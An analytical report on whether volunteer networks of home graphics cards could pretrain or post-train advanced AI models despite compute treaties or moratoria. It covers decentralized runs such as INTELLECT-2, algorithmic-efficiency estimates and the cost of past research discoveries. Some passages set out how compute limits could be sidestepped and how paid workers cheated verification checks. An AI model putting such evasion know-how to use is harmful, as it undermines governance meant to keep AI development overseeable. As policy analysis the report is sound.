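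These checks work best against laziness and crude sabotage. An update that improved ordinary predictions while teaching the model some hidden behavior would probably still score well on the test. Checking 100,000 participants would take far more computing than checking 20, unless most updates went unchecked.

In a pipeline, participants return intermediate results instead of complete updates, which makes it harder to score each participant separately. Pluralis relied on a gatekeeper, which checked that each newcomer ran unmodified software and issued it a signed credential that expired unless renewed. This keeps out casual cheats, but someone with full control of a computer may be able to pass the check with modified software.

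Failing hardware was easier to handle. During Pluralis-8B, contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once, around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. In tests on a smaller model, Avraham and colleagues found that training got worse only when fewer than about 85 percent of the parameter exchanges succeeded, and that it recovered once they removed the failing machines. Data centers have similar trouble. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, although, unlike the organizers of a decentralized run, it could replace the faulty parts and restart.

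The middle stages, where all the contributors' machines worked, achieved 19 to 22 percent of their chips' peak speed, close to the 20 percent assumed earlier for volunteers. But most of these machines had much better internet connections than a typical home.

### Who would run an illegal project

Every large run so far has had an identifiable organizer. Pluralis controlled who could join Pluralis-8B, did the averaging on its own servers and stored copies of the model in cloud storage. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare, a commercial storage provider. The organizers also had to adjust training as it went, lengthening the schedule when fewer participants than expected turned up and reducing the size of each update when progress stalled late in the run.

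In a fully peer-to-peer system, participants would find each other, check each other's work and reorganize after a failure without a central server. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training project had achieved this, although several were aiming for it. Pluralis-13B moved toward this by letting participants pass results directly to each other instead of through central programs.

Removing the servers would not settle who makes the decisions. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor because he believed its co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled a network that was supposed to have no owner. Dare accused Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant's projects and selling large amounts of the token to put pressure on the company, Unchained reported. Steeves denied taking away Covenant's right to moderate its own channels and said his token sales were less than 1 percent of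 what he had invested in Dare's teams, according to index.vn. Whoever is right, the dispute separated the most successful open training project from its network within weeks of publishing its model, while everything the project did was legal.

An illegal project would face the same disputes with fewer ways to settle them. It could not sign contracts, raise venture capital or rent cloud storage under its own name, and in the United States its leaders might face the 20-year prison sentences in the Sanders and Casar bill. Its leader could be anonymous, like Bitcoin's inventor, whose identity has never been established. But Bitcoin's software largely ran itself once people had adopted it, while a training run needs someone whom thousands of strangers trust to choose the data, fix bugs and decide when to change course. An organizer living openly in a country outside the agreement would find all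 of this easier, and could probably get data-center chips there too.

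## Improving already released models without a new large training run

Volunteers who post-train an open-weight model benefit from all the compute used to pretrain it. Post-training can also suit scattered hardware much better than pretraining does. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating attempts at problems, and any machine that can hold the model can do this without exchanging gradients or activations with other machines.

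### Asynchronous reinforcement learning, step by step

In reinforcement learning, a language model tries to solve problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The best-documented example over the internet is INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained in spring 2025. Contributors' machines generated the attempts, and one central cluster did the training. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a loop that works roughly like this:

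1. The central cluster, called the trainer, publishes the current version of the model. The contributors' machines, called workers, download it through relay servers.
2. The workers write 16 answers to each problem. A formula based on the worker's address picks its problems, so nobody can choose the easy ones.
3. A program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For math it compares the answer with the known solution, and for code it runs tests.
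4. The worker uploads its answers with small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. A validator recomputes a random sample of the fingerprints to confirm that the worker ran the right model.
5. The trainer compares the 16 answers to each problem. If four are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The trainer adjusts the parameters to make the above-average answers more probable and the others less so. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn, and the trainer discards them.
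6. The trainer publishes the new version, and the loop starts again.

In the synchronous form of this method, workers wait for the new version of the model before they write more answers. In the asynchronous form, they keep writing with the version they have while the trainer computes and the next version downloads. The trainer therefore learns from answers from a slightly outdated model, which was two versions behind in INTELLECT-2. Jaghouar and colleagues tested whether this does any harm by repeating an earlier synchronous run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model asynchronously. Even with answers four versions old, the model's scores rose as fast as in the synchronous run.

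Workers upload very little. An answer of 10,000 tokens with its fingerprints takes about 120 kilobytes, which a 60 Mbps home connection sends in about a sixtieth of a second. Downloads are the larger burden. Each new version of INTELLECT-2 was 62 GB and took an average of 14 minutes to reach the workers, at about 590 Mbps. At 200 Mbps the download would take 41 minutes, but the trainer finished a new version about every half hour, so a home worker would skip some versions and fall three or four behind, about the largest lag tested. The worker would also download about 700 GB in an eight-hour night, using up a one-terabyte monthly data cap in less than two nights.

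Generating text also suits gaming cards better than training does. To generate each token, a card must read all the parameters it uses from memory, so memory speed usually limits its speed, as Epoch AI notes. By that measure, an RTX 5090 is equivalent to more than half an H100, rather than a fifth.

### What INTELLECT-2 achieved

In two weeks of experiments, Prime Intellect further trained QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 285,000 math and coding problems. The workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, partly because they had to keep generating answers until there was a full batch useful for training. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this ratio to rise as models attempt harder problems and succeed less often.

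Epoch AI says more than 800 machines contributed to Prime Intellect's run, ranging from consumer hardware to servers full of H100s. It is unclear how much of the work gaming cards did. Prime Intellect's announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, said that a machine with four RTX 3090s was enough to take part and that slower machines would get problems with shorter answers. Few gamers own four such cards. Jaghouar and colleagues thank only 18 contributors by name, at least one of them a co-author. If that list is nearly complete, the average contributor ran more than 40 machines, which suggests rented servers more than home computers.

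A single gaming card could not hold QwQ-32B in the 16-bit format that the workers used. In 4-bit form, the model would take about 16 GB and fit on an RTX 4090, but the validator's fingerprints are designed to catch workers who run compressed versions. A project for single cards would need a looser check, which would also allow more cheating.

The gains were small:

| Test (percent) | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
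|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the largest gain is less than one extra problem. Jaghouar and colleagues think the IFEval score fell because they trained the model only on math and code. They also wanted the model to keep its reasoning to a length the user asks for, but it didn't learn to.

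Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the modest gains to the starting model, QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. In preliminary tests, training also became unstable as it went on, and QwQ-32B was less stable than a model of the same size that had not been through reinforcement learning. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that each round of reinforcement learning makes the next one harder. If they are right, volunteers would struggle to keep improving released models, because many have already had at least one round.

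### Decentralized post-training since then

Prime Intellect's next project, SYNTHETIC-2, produced data but did not train a model. Over three days in mid-2025, contributors generated four million answers to reasoning problems, according to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025). Of the 1,253 GPUs that took part, 736 were H100s or H200s in eight-chip servers. Even if all the others were RTX 4090s, gaming cards would have supplied only about a tenth of the total arithmetic speed and at most a sixth of the memory bandwidth.

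The release also said the next step was another distributed reinforcement learning run. But Prime Intellect trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, centrally, on up to 512 H200s. It started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Z.ai had published without post-training (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). INTELLECT-3 scored 69.3 percent on a newer version of LiveCodeBench, 8 percent better than Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same model. On AIME 2025 it scored 88.0 percent, matching a newer Z.ai model with more than three times as many parameters. An outside team can therefore improve a model a lot, provided the developer publishes the raw pretrained version and the team has a cluster.

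Evidence of decentralized post-training from 2026 is thin. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a 36-billion-parameter model that the company post-trained entirely over the internet, but on machines in data centers. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a run on the Bittensor network in which a central trainer and paid outside workers trained a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Its payment formula gives the most productive workers a more than proportional share to stop people from splitting one operation into many accounts, which favors large operators over households. The top worker produced over 7,000 attempts every six minutes, about 55 times as many as one A100 data-center chip produced with the standard software.

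Paid workers also found ways to cheat. Some generated answers with a smaller, faster model, then ran the correct model over the finished text to get valid fingerprints. Others slipped the solution into the opening words of an answer. Templar Research now also checks whether the correct model would plausibly have chosen the words workers submit.

*SAPO, Efficient LM Post-Training with Collective RL*, from the start-up Gensyn, describes a method that needs neither a central trainer nor large downloads. Each participant trains its own model and shares its attempts with the others as text. Gensyn's network was open to anyone in May 2026, according to *Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz. But each participant can train only a model that fits on its own hardware, about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on the best gaming cards, and adding participants would not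 produce a larger model.

### How much computing post-training takes

Developers of open models seldom publish how much compute they used for post-training, so the available figures are rough. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that DeepSeek made by post-training V3, at about 4 × 10^24. The difference suggests that post-training took about 10^24 FLOP, but both numbers are rounded, so the true figure could be far lower or twice as high.

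The size of the INTELLECT-2 run gives a rough estimate of its compute. Each step used 4,096 answers. At about 6,000 tokens per answer, the middle of the target lengths, the trainer used roughly 5 × 10^18 FLOP per step. Two weeks at 29 minutes a step allows 700 steps, and the workers used 4.5 times as much compute as the trainer. The total is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

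| | FLOP | Compared with the treaty draft's 10^23 limit |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (rough estimate) | 2 × 10^22 | A fifth |
| 512 H200s for two weeks at 30 percent efficiency | 1.8 × 10^23 | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | About 10^24 | 10 times |
| Volunteer network, low case, 100 days | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 times |
| Volunteer network, middle case, 100 days | 5.8 × 10^24 | 58 times |

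Gaming cards could easily supply this much computing. About 1,700 owners, each lending a card for eight hours a night, would reach 10^23 FLOP in 100 days. The cards would lose little to the averaging penalty that hurts decentralized pretraining, because they never average anything.

Under the weaker kinds of freeze, improving released models would not require gaming cards. MIRI says training with about 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so 10^23 FLOP should cost about $100,000 on rented data-center chips. Post-training DeepSeek-R1 would be legal under the reported terms of the Sanders and Casar bill, because the model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

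The chip treaty is the only freeze under which home computers would matter, and its limit on post-training would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public, but they think governments can prevent large modifications. Their own figures make this doubtful, because 16 H100s, the most that anyone could own without monitoring, would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. A small company could therefore break the limit with $500,000 of chips and no volunteers. If volunteers generated the answers, the same chips could do the training, about a fifth of the total computation, in 15 days.

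### Models too large for home cards

INTELLECT-2's model was small enough for a trainer of that size. Training 32 billion parameters takes about 510 GB of memory, or seven H100s. A model the size of INTELLECT-3 would need 21 H100s, and one the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, would need about 134, more than eight times the unmonitored limit. Moving some of the data into ordinary memory would reduce the number of H100s needed but slow training, and getting DeepSeek-R1 under the limit would require moving most of it.

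The workers face the same problem on a smaller scale. SYNTHETIC-2 used a version of DeepSeek-R1 to write some of its answers and split the model over several machines in a pipeline. One configuration in the release requires either a single server with 1,128 GB of GPU memory or two servers with 640 GB each. It would take 47 RTX 4090s to provide 1,128 GB. The project's other models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, which gaming cards could handle far more easily.

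Even in 4-bit form, DeepSeek-R1 would fill 14 RTX 4090s. If the cards were in different homes, each token would have to pass through all 14 before the model could start the next one. With a 30-millisecond delay between one card and the next, that would take 0.42 seconds per token, or 70 minutes for a 10,000-token answer. The cards could work on many answers at once, so little computing power would be wasted, but unless training slowed down, the answers would come from a model several versions older than the one being trained.

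Newer kinds of training make this harder. Senghaas and colleagues needed room for at least 64,000 tokens on some of their harder problems, because the model was learning to use tools over many turns. At the same speed, a sequence of that length would take over seven hours. The workers also have to run the code that the model writes. Jaghouar and colleagues considered their safeguards good enough for simple programming puzzles, but not for tasks where the model works with files on the machine.

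### Copying a stronger model

Distillation can improve a model with less compute. A weaker model trains on a stronger model's answers to many problems. Part of SYNTHETIC-2 was meant for this. If its four million answers averaged 5,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the 10^22 FLOP at which the treaty draft starts to require approval.

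Distillation can't raise a student model much above its teacher. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 6 to 11 points below R1 on all five tests in the table of INTELLECT-2's results. The student's size doesn't explain all of this gap, because QwQ-32B, which is the same size, beat R1 or came within about two points of it on four of the five tests. A project can discard the teacher's wrong answers and train the student only on the correct ones, which might make the student more reliable than the teacher. But the student would get no examples from problems that the teacher never solves.

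Reinforcement learning has no such fixed ceiling, but it also depends on what the model can already do occasionally. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered set of math problems, it barely improved, but it improved significantly once they removed the problems it solved more than half the time or less than one time in eight. A model that never succeeds gets no signal to learn from, so people have to supply problems slightly beyond its current ability and replace them with harder ones as it improves.

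### New abilities or wider access

The danger in most of what volunteers could do with these methods is proliferation. They could improve a published model's programming ability, or transfer a strong open model's skills to one that runs on a single graphics card.

Volunteers would have a realistic chance of surpassing the best model only if a chip treaty kept that model from improving, and most plausibly at one narrow skill. A program would have to be able to score that skill, as it can for solving math problems or breaking into a test computer. Starting from a published model already close to the frontier would also help. INTELLECT-2 is weak evidence that volunteers could do this, because it gained about two points in the subjects it practiced and lost two in following instructions. INTELLECT-3 is stronger evidence for the training method, but its training needed hundreds of data-center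 chips in one place.

Wider access could also increase frontier risk. MIRI singles out models that can do AI research, because if they spread widely, governments would find it harder to verify that nobody was doing banned research. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, and programs can score at least part of that work.

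## How fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling

A volunteer network of plausible size could put the equivalent of roughly 10^24 FLOP into one model, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. That amount trains a more capable model each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less compute. If the compute needed falls fast enough, home computers could eventually reproduce a model like Grok 4 without the network growing. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of under 2 to a factor of 60. At the slow end, volunteers would need more than a decade to match Grok 4, and at the fast end about a year and a half.

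### How researchers measure it

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much training compute it took to reach the same level of ability in different years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. This figure counts operations, not hours or dollars, so faster chips don't affect it. In measurements of this kind, better training data usually reduces the compute needed, because a model can learn the same ability from less text when the text is better.

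The AlexNet figure measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability. Frontier progress is how much better methods improve the strongest new models. It is harder to measure because a direct test would mean spending today's training budget on an old design, which no company has a reason to do. Researchers instead rely on scaling laws, formulas fitted to models of different sizes that predict how well a design would do with more compute.

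### Three estimates

The usual starting point is about 3 times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They then fitted a scaling law:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Better methods are represented by making each parameter and each token count for more every year, at the growth rate that best fits the scores. At that rate, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 percent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from post-training.

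A later paper with the same lead author arrived at about 6 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, a little like chess ratings. They related ability to training compute:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much a model's ability rises with each unit increase in ln(compute), and b is the quality of its methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta trained the four models in each family with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, so comparing them shows the effect of compute. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to raise ln(compute) by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, which means using about 6 times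 as much compute (e^1.77).

The weak point is the estimate of k, which is based on only twelve models. The first LLaMA family gives an efficiency gain of 5 times a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. Including the statistical error in each family, the estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The team trusts the LLaMA 3.1 figure least but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimate is for catch-up progress alone. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports published estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The 60 comes from a colleague at MIRI, who tried a more direct method in December 2025. For each of a dozen score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher picked the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model,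 then fitted a trend line to their compute over time. The weighted average of the slopes was a factor of about 60 a year, and the median was 16. Individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000, so neither summary figure is very solid. The researcher's best guess was 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

### Why the estimates differ

A single dataset can produce nearly the whole range of estimates. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. Using ten times as much compute raised a model's log-odds (a version of the score with no ceiling at 100 percent) by 0.79. Release in the last third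 of the period rather than the first raised it by 0.69, the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79)). The midpoints of the first and last thirds are about 19 months apart, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 3.5 per year.

That is the progress of the average model. Mertens and his co-authors also tracked the smallest model that could score 15 percent, after a correction for guessing. Its compute fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. A major developer's model first passed that score in January 2023. If both drops ran from then until the data ended in March 2025, they average about 6-fold and 60-fold a year. Estimates are higher when they follow the smallest models to reach a score instead of typical models.

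The records are a poor guide even for a project with little compute, which would copy the most efficient recipe it could find. One reason is that volunteers can copy only what is public. Mertens and colleagues calculate that techniques specific to one company contributed about as much to the 50-fold drop as techniques shared across the field. The shared techniques alone account for the 7.5-fold gain, or 3.5 times a year.

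Errors in the compute estimates can also make the decline look faster than it is. A search for the model that used the least compute will also pick up models whose compute was underestimated. An early version of the MIRI analysis gave a decline of about 200 times a year because the database had wrong figures for a few models. The starting figure can also be too high. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the score levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. But removing Grok 3 and another suspect model lowered the weighted average only to 44 times a year and left the median at 16.

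The estimates also count different kinds of improvement. The 2.7 figure excludes post-training, and the 6 figure excludes distilled models, which learned from a stronger model's answers. The MIRI figures include both. In an appendix, *Rosetta Stone* tries a direct method close to MIRI's and finds yearly improvements of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of about 10, but calls the result unreliable.

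Estimates published in 2026 differ. The lowest recent figure, 1.6 times a year, comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds the data and model size fixed and so excludes two important ways of saving compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several estimates and finds a rate close to 2.7 times a year, whether the estimates are based on training or on running models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) repeats the upper figure.

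*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of the halving time: 8, 6 and 7½ months. One is based on how well models predict text, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the falling price of running models. Estimates with such different bases could easily have differed, and their agreement doesn't confirm any of them.

The compute needed for catch-up progress is probably falling faster than 3-fold a year, because post-training has made so much difference since 2023. Even a critic who thought the MIRI method unreliable agreed. The critic and the researcher also made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The researcher expected someone to match its score within a year using about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, and the critic expected about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall.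 The deadline passed on 29 September 2026, so anyone with good compute estimates for this year's models could now score both forecasts. Until someone does, about 10-fold a year is a reasonable central guess for catch-up, though the true rate could be much higher or lower.

### How many years until a small run matches a large one

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by the same factor every year, the waiting time is:

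years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Grok 4 was trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times 10^24. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 6-fold each year, a 10^24 FLOP training run could match Grok 4 after log(500) ÷ log(6), or 3.5 years. The table gives the wait for other training sizes and rates of decline.

| Compute available for the new run | 3 times a year | 6 times | 16 times | 60 times |
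|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (reported limit in the Sanders and Casar bill) | 3.6 years | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10^24 FLOP (treaty draft's limit, and roughly what a volunteer network could manage) | 5.7 years | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10^22 FLOP (16 H100s for a week) | 9.8 years | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP (one RTX 5090 for a year at 20 percent efficiency) | 11.7 years | 7.2 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

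Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the compute needed to match it falls 60-fold a year from then, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be enough around January 2027. If it falls 3-fold a year, that would take until early 2031. The central guess of 10-fold a year gives 2.7 years, or the spring of 2028. These dates are approximate. At the bottom of the *Rosetta Stone* range, the compute needed does not fall at all, and a run of that size would never match Grok 4.

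The starting point is also uncertain. Mertens and colleagues use an unofficial estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Starting from the GPT-4.5 estimate would add 1.9 years to every entry in the first column and half a year to every entry in the last column.

A treaty's threshold would become less restrictive in the same way while governments negotiated. MIRI imagined its draft taking effect one to two years after publication. If the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after a two-year delay would be as good as a run of 9 × 10^24 at the start. If it fell 60-fold a year, the equivalent would be 3.6 × 10^27, about seven times Grok 4's compute. MIRI chose 10^24, gambling that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available when the treaty began. The risk depends heavily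 on which column of the table is right.

Barnett argues that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold as methods improved, and track smaller and smaller clusters. He thinks restricting compute would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, but the spread of hardware only difficult to reverse. The last row of the table shows when one card could match Grok 4 if the trend held that far, which is a long extrapolation. The card's memory would also limit it to a model of about 1.5 billion parameters.

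### Matching an old model and passing the best one

The table only covers matching a model from 2025. Efficiency gains don't help volunteers pass the best current model while companies keep training. A better method lets a volunteer network do more with 10^24 FLOP, but a company using the same method can also do more with 10^27, so it keeps its lead in compute.

By the *Rosetta Stone* figures, the best models have gained about 0.55 units of ability a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year. Under a construction moratorium, a volunteer network that stayed the same size would therefore improve a little over half as fast as the frontier. It would match newer models each year but fall further behind the best one.

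Mertens and colleagues give compute an even larger role, attributing 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to it. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and they calculate that this increase alone explains the whole improvement. But their data leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a new record on the *Rosetta Stone* scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and developers made these mostly by changing the training method. Mertens and colleagues report that when they add ten reasoning models to the data, frontier progress depends less on compute, although compute remains the largest factor.

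Volunteers could catch up with the frontier only if the freeze stopped it, and the wait would depend on when the freeze began. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year from July 2025 until a treaty took effect at the start of 2027, the largest run would have used about 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP. A network limited to 10^24 FLOP would then need 4.8 years to match it if the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, and 2.1 years if it fell 60-fold. At the slower rate, each year of delay before the freeze would add almost a year to the wait. These estimates assume that methods would keep improving at the old pace, although the labs that produced most of the improvements would have lost their machines.

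### What small models borrow from large ones

Some catch-up progress comes from frontier models. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, use the large model to write or filter training text, or learn from its existence that an ability is possible. This help isn't counted in the small model's training compute.

The 50-fold drop that Mertens and colleagues measured runs from Google's Flan-UL2, at about 10^23.1 FLOP, to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 10^21.4. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original. The Minitron figure doesn't include the compute used to train the original, so a group that had no larger model to start from could not have done the same with 10^21.4 FLOP.

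Under a freeze, volunteers could still distill existing models to catch up with abilities that existed when it began, but no stronger teacher models would appear. The estimates of 16 and 60 times a year come from a period when a better model to learn from appeared every few months, and the rate would probably fall as small models got closer to the best model available.

### What newer models cost to run

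Training compute also understates what recent models need, because many of them rely more on computation done after training. The MIRI researcher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took roughly 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10^23 and scored higher, which looks like an elevenfold gain in efficiency. But the newer model reasons at length, so it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. At typical prices, the newer model cost about $38 to test and the older one $3.40, although providers' prices vary a lot. The higher cost of each answer therefore offsets part of the saving in training.

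*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It attributes about a factor of 3 to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Yet the total cost of testing new models has stayed flat or risen, because developers keep making them larger and letting them reason for longer. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI prices were falling by a factor of 13 a year. This also measures prices, so it shouldn't be used as the training rate in the formula above.

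If a model trained with little compute has to write seven times as many tokens, volunteers with slow hardware need longer to use it. Reinforcement learning also takes more compute, because the workers have to generate more tokens. Barnett points out that running a model for longer is a separate way to raise its abilities. If reaching a dangerous level that way takes a lot of compute, he notes, it may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

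### Whether the trend holds for very small runs

Benchmarks probably make small models look better than they are. Developers train for the tests that buyers look at, and questions from older tests leak into training data. Recent models benefit most from both, and they also set the efficiency records. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this in mathematics. After they adjusted for developer and date, the most compute-efficient tenth of models were at least 186 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth on a math benchmark, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. They suspect that some developers trained for math in particular. A small model that matches Grok 4 on ten benchmarks might still be much worse at long, untidy tasks such as breaking into a network or running experiments.

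Better algorithms may also save less compute in smaller training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study that Gundlach worked on, compared old and new designs at tiny scales. At 10^16 FLOP, which a good gaming card can do in under ten minutes, a decade of better methods may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues' 2024 trend implies 22,000-fold over roughly the same time, and ordinary hardware improvement would have given 32-fold. The study attributes 72 percent of the gains at 2023 compute levels (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

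If that is right, progress has come in a few large jumps, and a smooth yearly rate is a poor way to predict the next five years. *From AGI to ASI* argues instead that most of the improvement comes from many small changes. The 2024 study falls in between, since it attributes about a fifth of the gains over nine years to the transformer.

The runs that volunteers could manage, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, are far larger than the ones in those experiments, so they should keep more of the benefit, but nobody knows how much more. *Rosetta Stone* assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale because there was too little data to check. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that they had no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones, and that they had not directly observed any gain in their data as large as the trend predicted.

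The size of the resulting models is another reason for doubt. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP trains a model of about 90 billion parameters, and a run of 10^22 trains one of about 9 billion. A 9-billion-parameter model can store only a limited number of facts, however well it is trained. It might learn to reason as well as Grok 4 on short problems, but it would probably have to look things up to match Grok 4 on questions that depend on broad knowledge.

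## Whether AI research could advance without data centers

The waiting times in the previous section depend on researchers finding better methods at the old pace. A strict freeze might slow that pace, because AI companies use their data centers to find and test methods as well as to train finished models. If better methods come mostly from good ideas, research would go on under a freeze, and home computers could do more each year with the same hardware. But if they come mostly from large experiments, the compute needed for a given ability would fall much more slowly.

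The history of AI research supports both views. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he observes that researchers used to build knowledge into their systems by hand, but breakthroughs came more often from simple algorithms that could use more compute. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments. But researchers had to invent those simple algorithms, and the experiments behind some of the most important ones were tiny.

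### What past discoveries cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to discover 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Each estimate is the total compute for every model trained in the innovation's original paper. The table shows some of these estimates and how long one RTX 5090, running at 20 percent efficiency, would need to do the same computation.

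| Innovation | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split words into tokens (2016) | 9 × 10^18 | 2.5 days |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 11 days |
| AdamW, an optimizer (2018) | 1.8 × 10^19 | 5 days |
| RMSNorm, which keeps activations at a stable size (2019) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 38 days |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips (2020) | Negligible | Not possible: it needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s |
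| FlashAttention, a faster way to do the same arithmetic (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 6 months |

The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than half that of a single RTX 5090. But nine of the 36 innovations, including ZeRO, needed a lot of hardware for a short time, even though they took almost no computing in total.

Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have found about half of the 36 innovations if their compute had been limited to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. He got about the same result for a limit of eight H100s per developer, which is half of what the MIRI treaty draft would leave unmonitored. He concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

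That conclusion depends on published papers, which leave out failed experiments. A researcher who tried thirty ideas and published one used far more compute than the paper shows. Barnett also counted only the compute used in the paper that introduced each innovation, and later teams often used much more to confirm that it worked in large models. He had no access to the internal methods of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. But the amounts researchers used aren't the minimum they needed, because they would be more careful if they had less compute.

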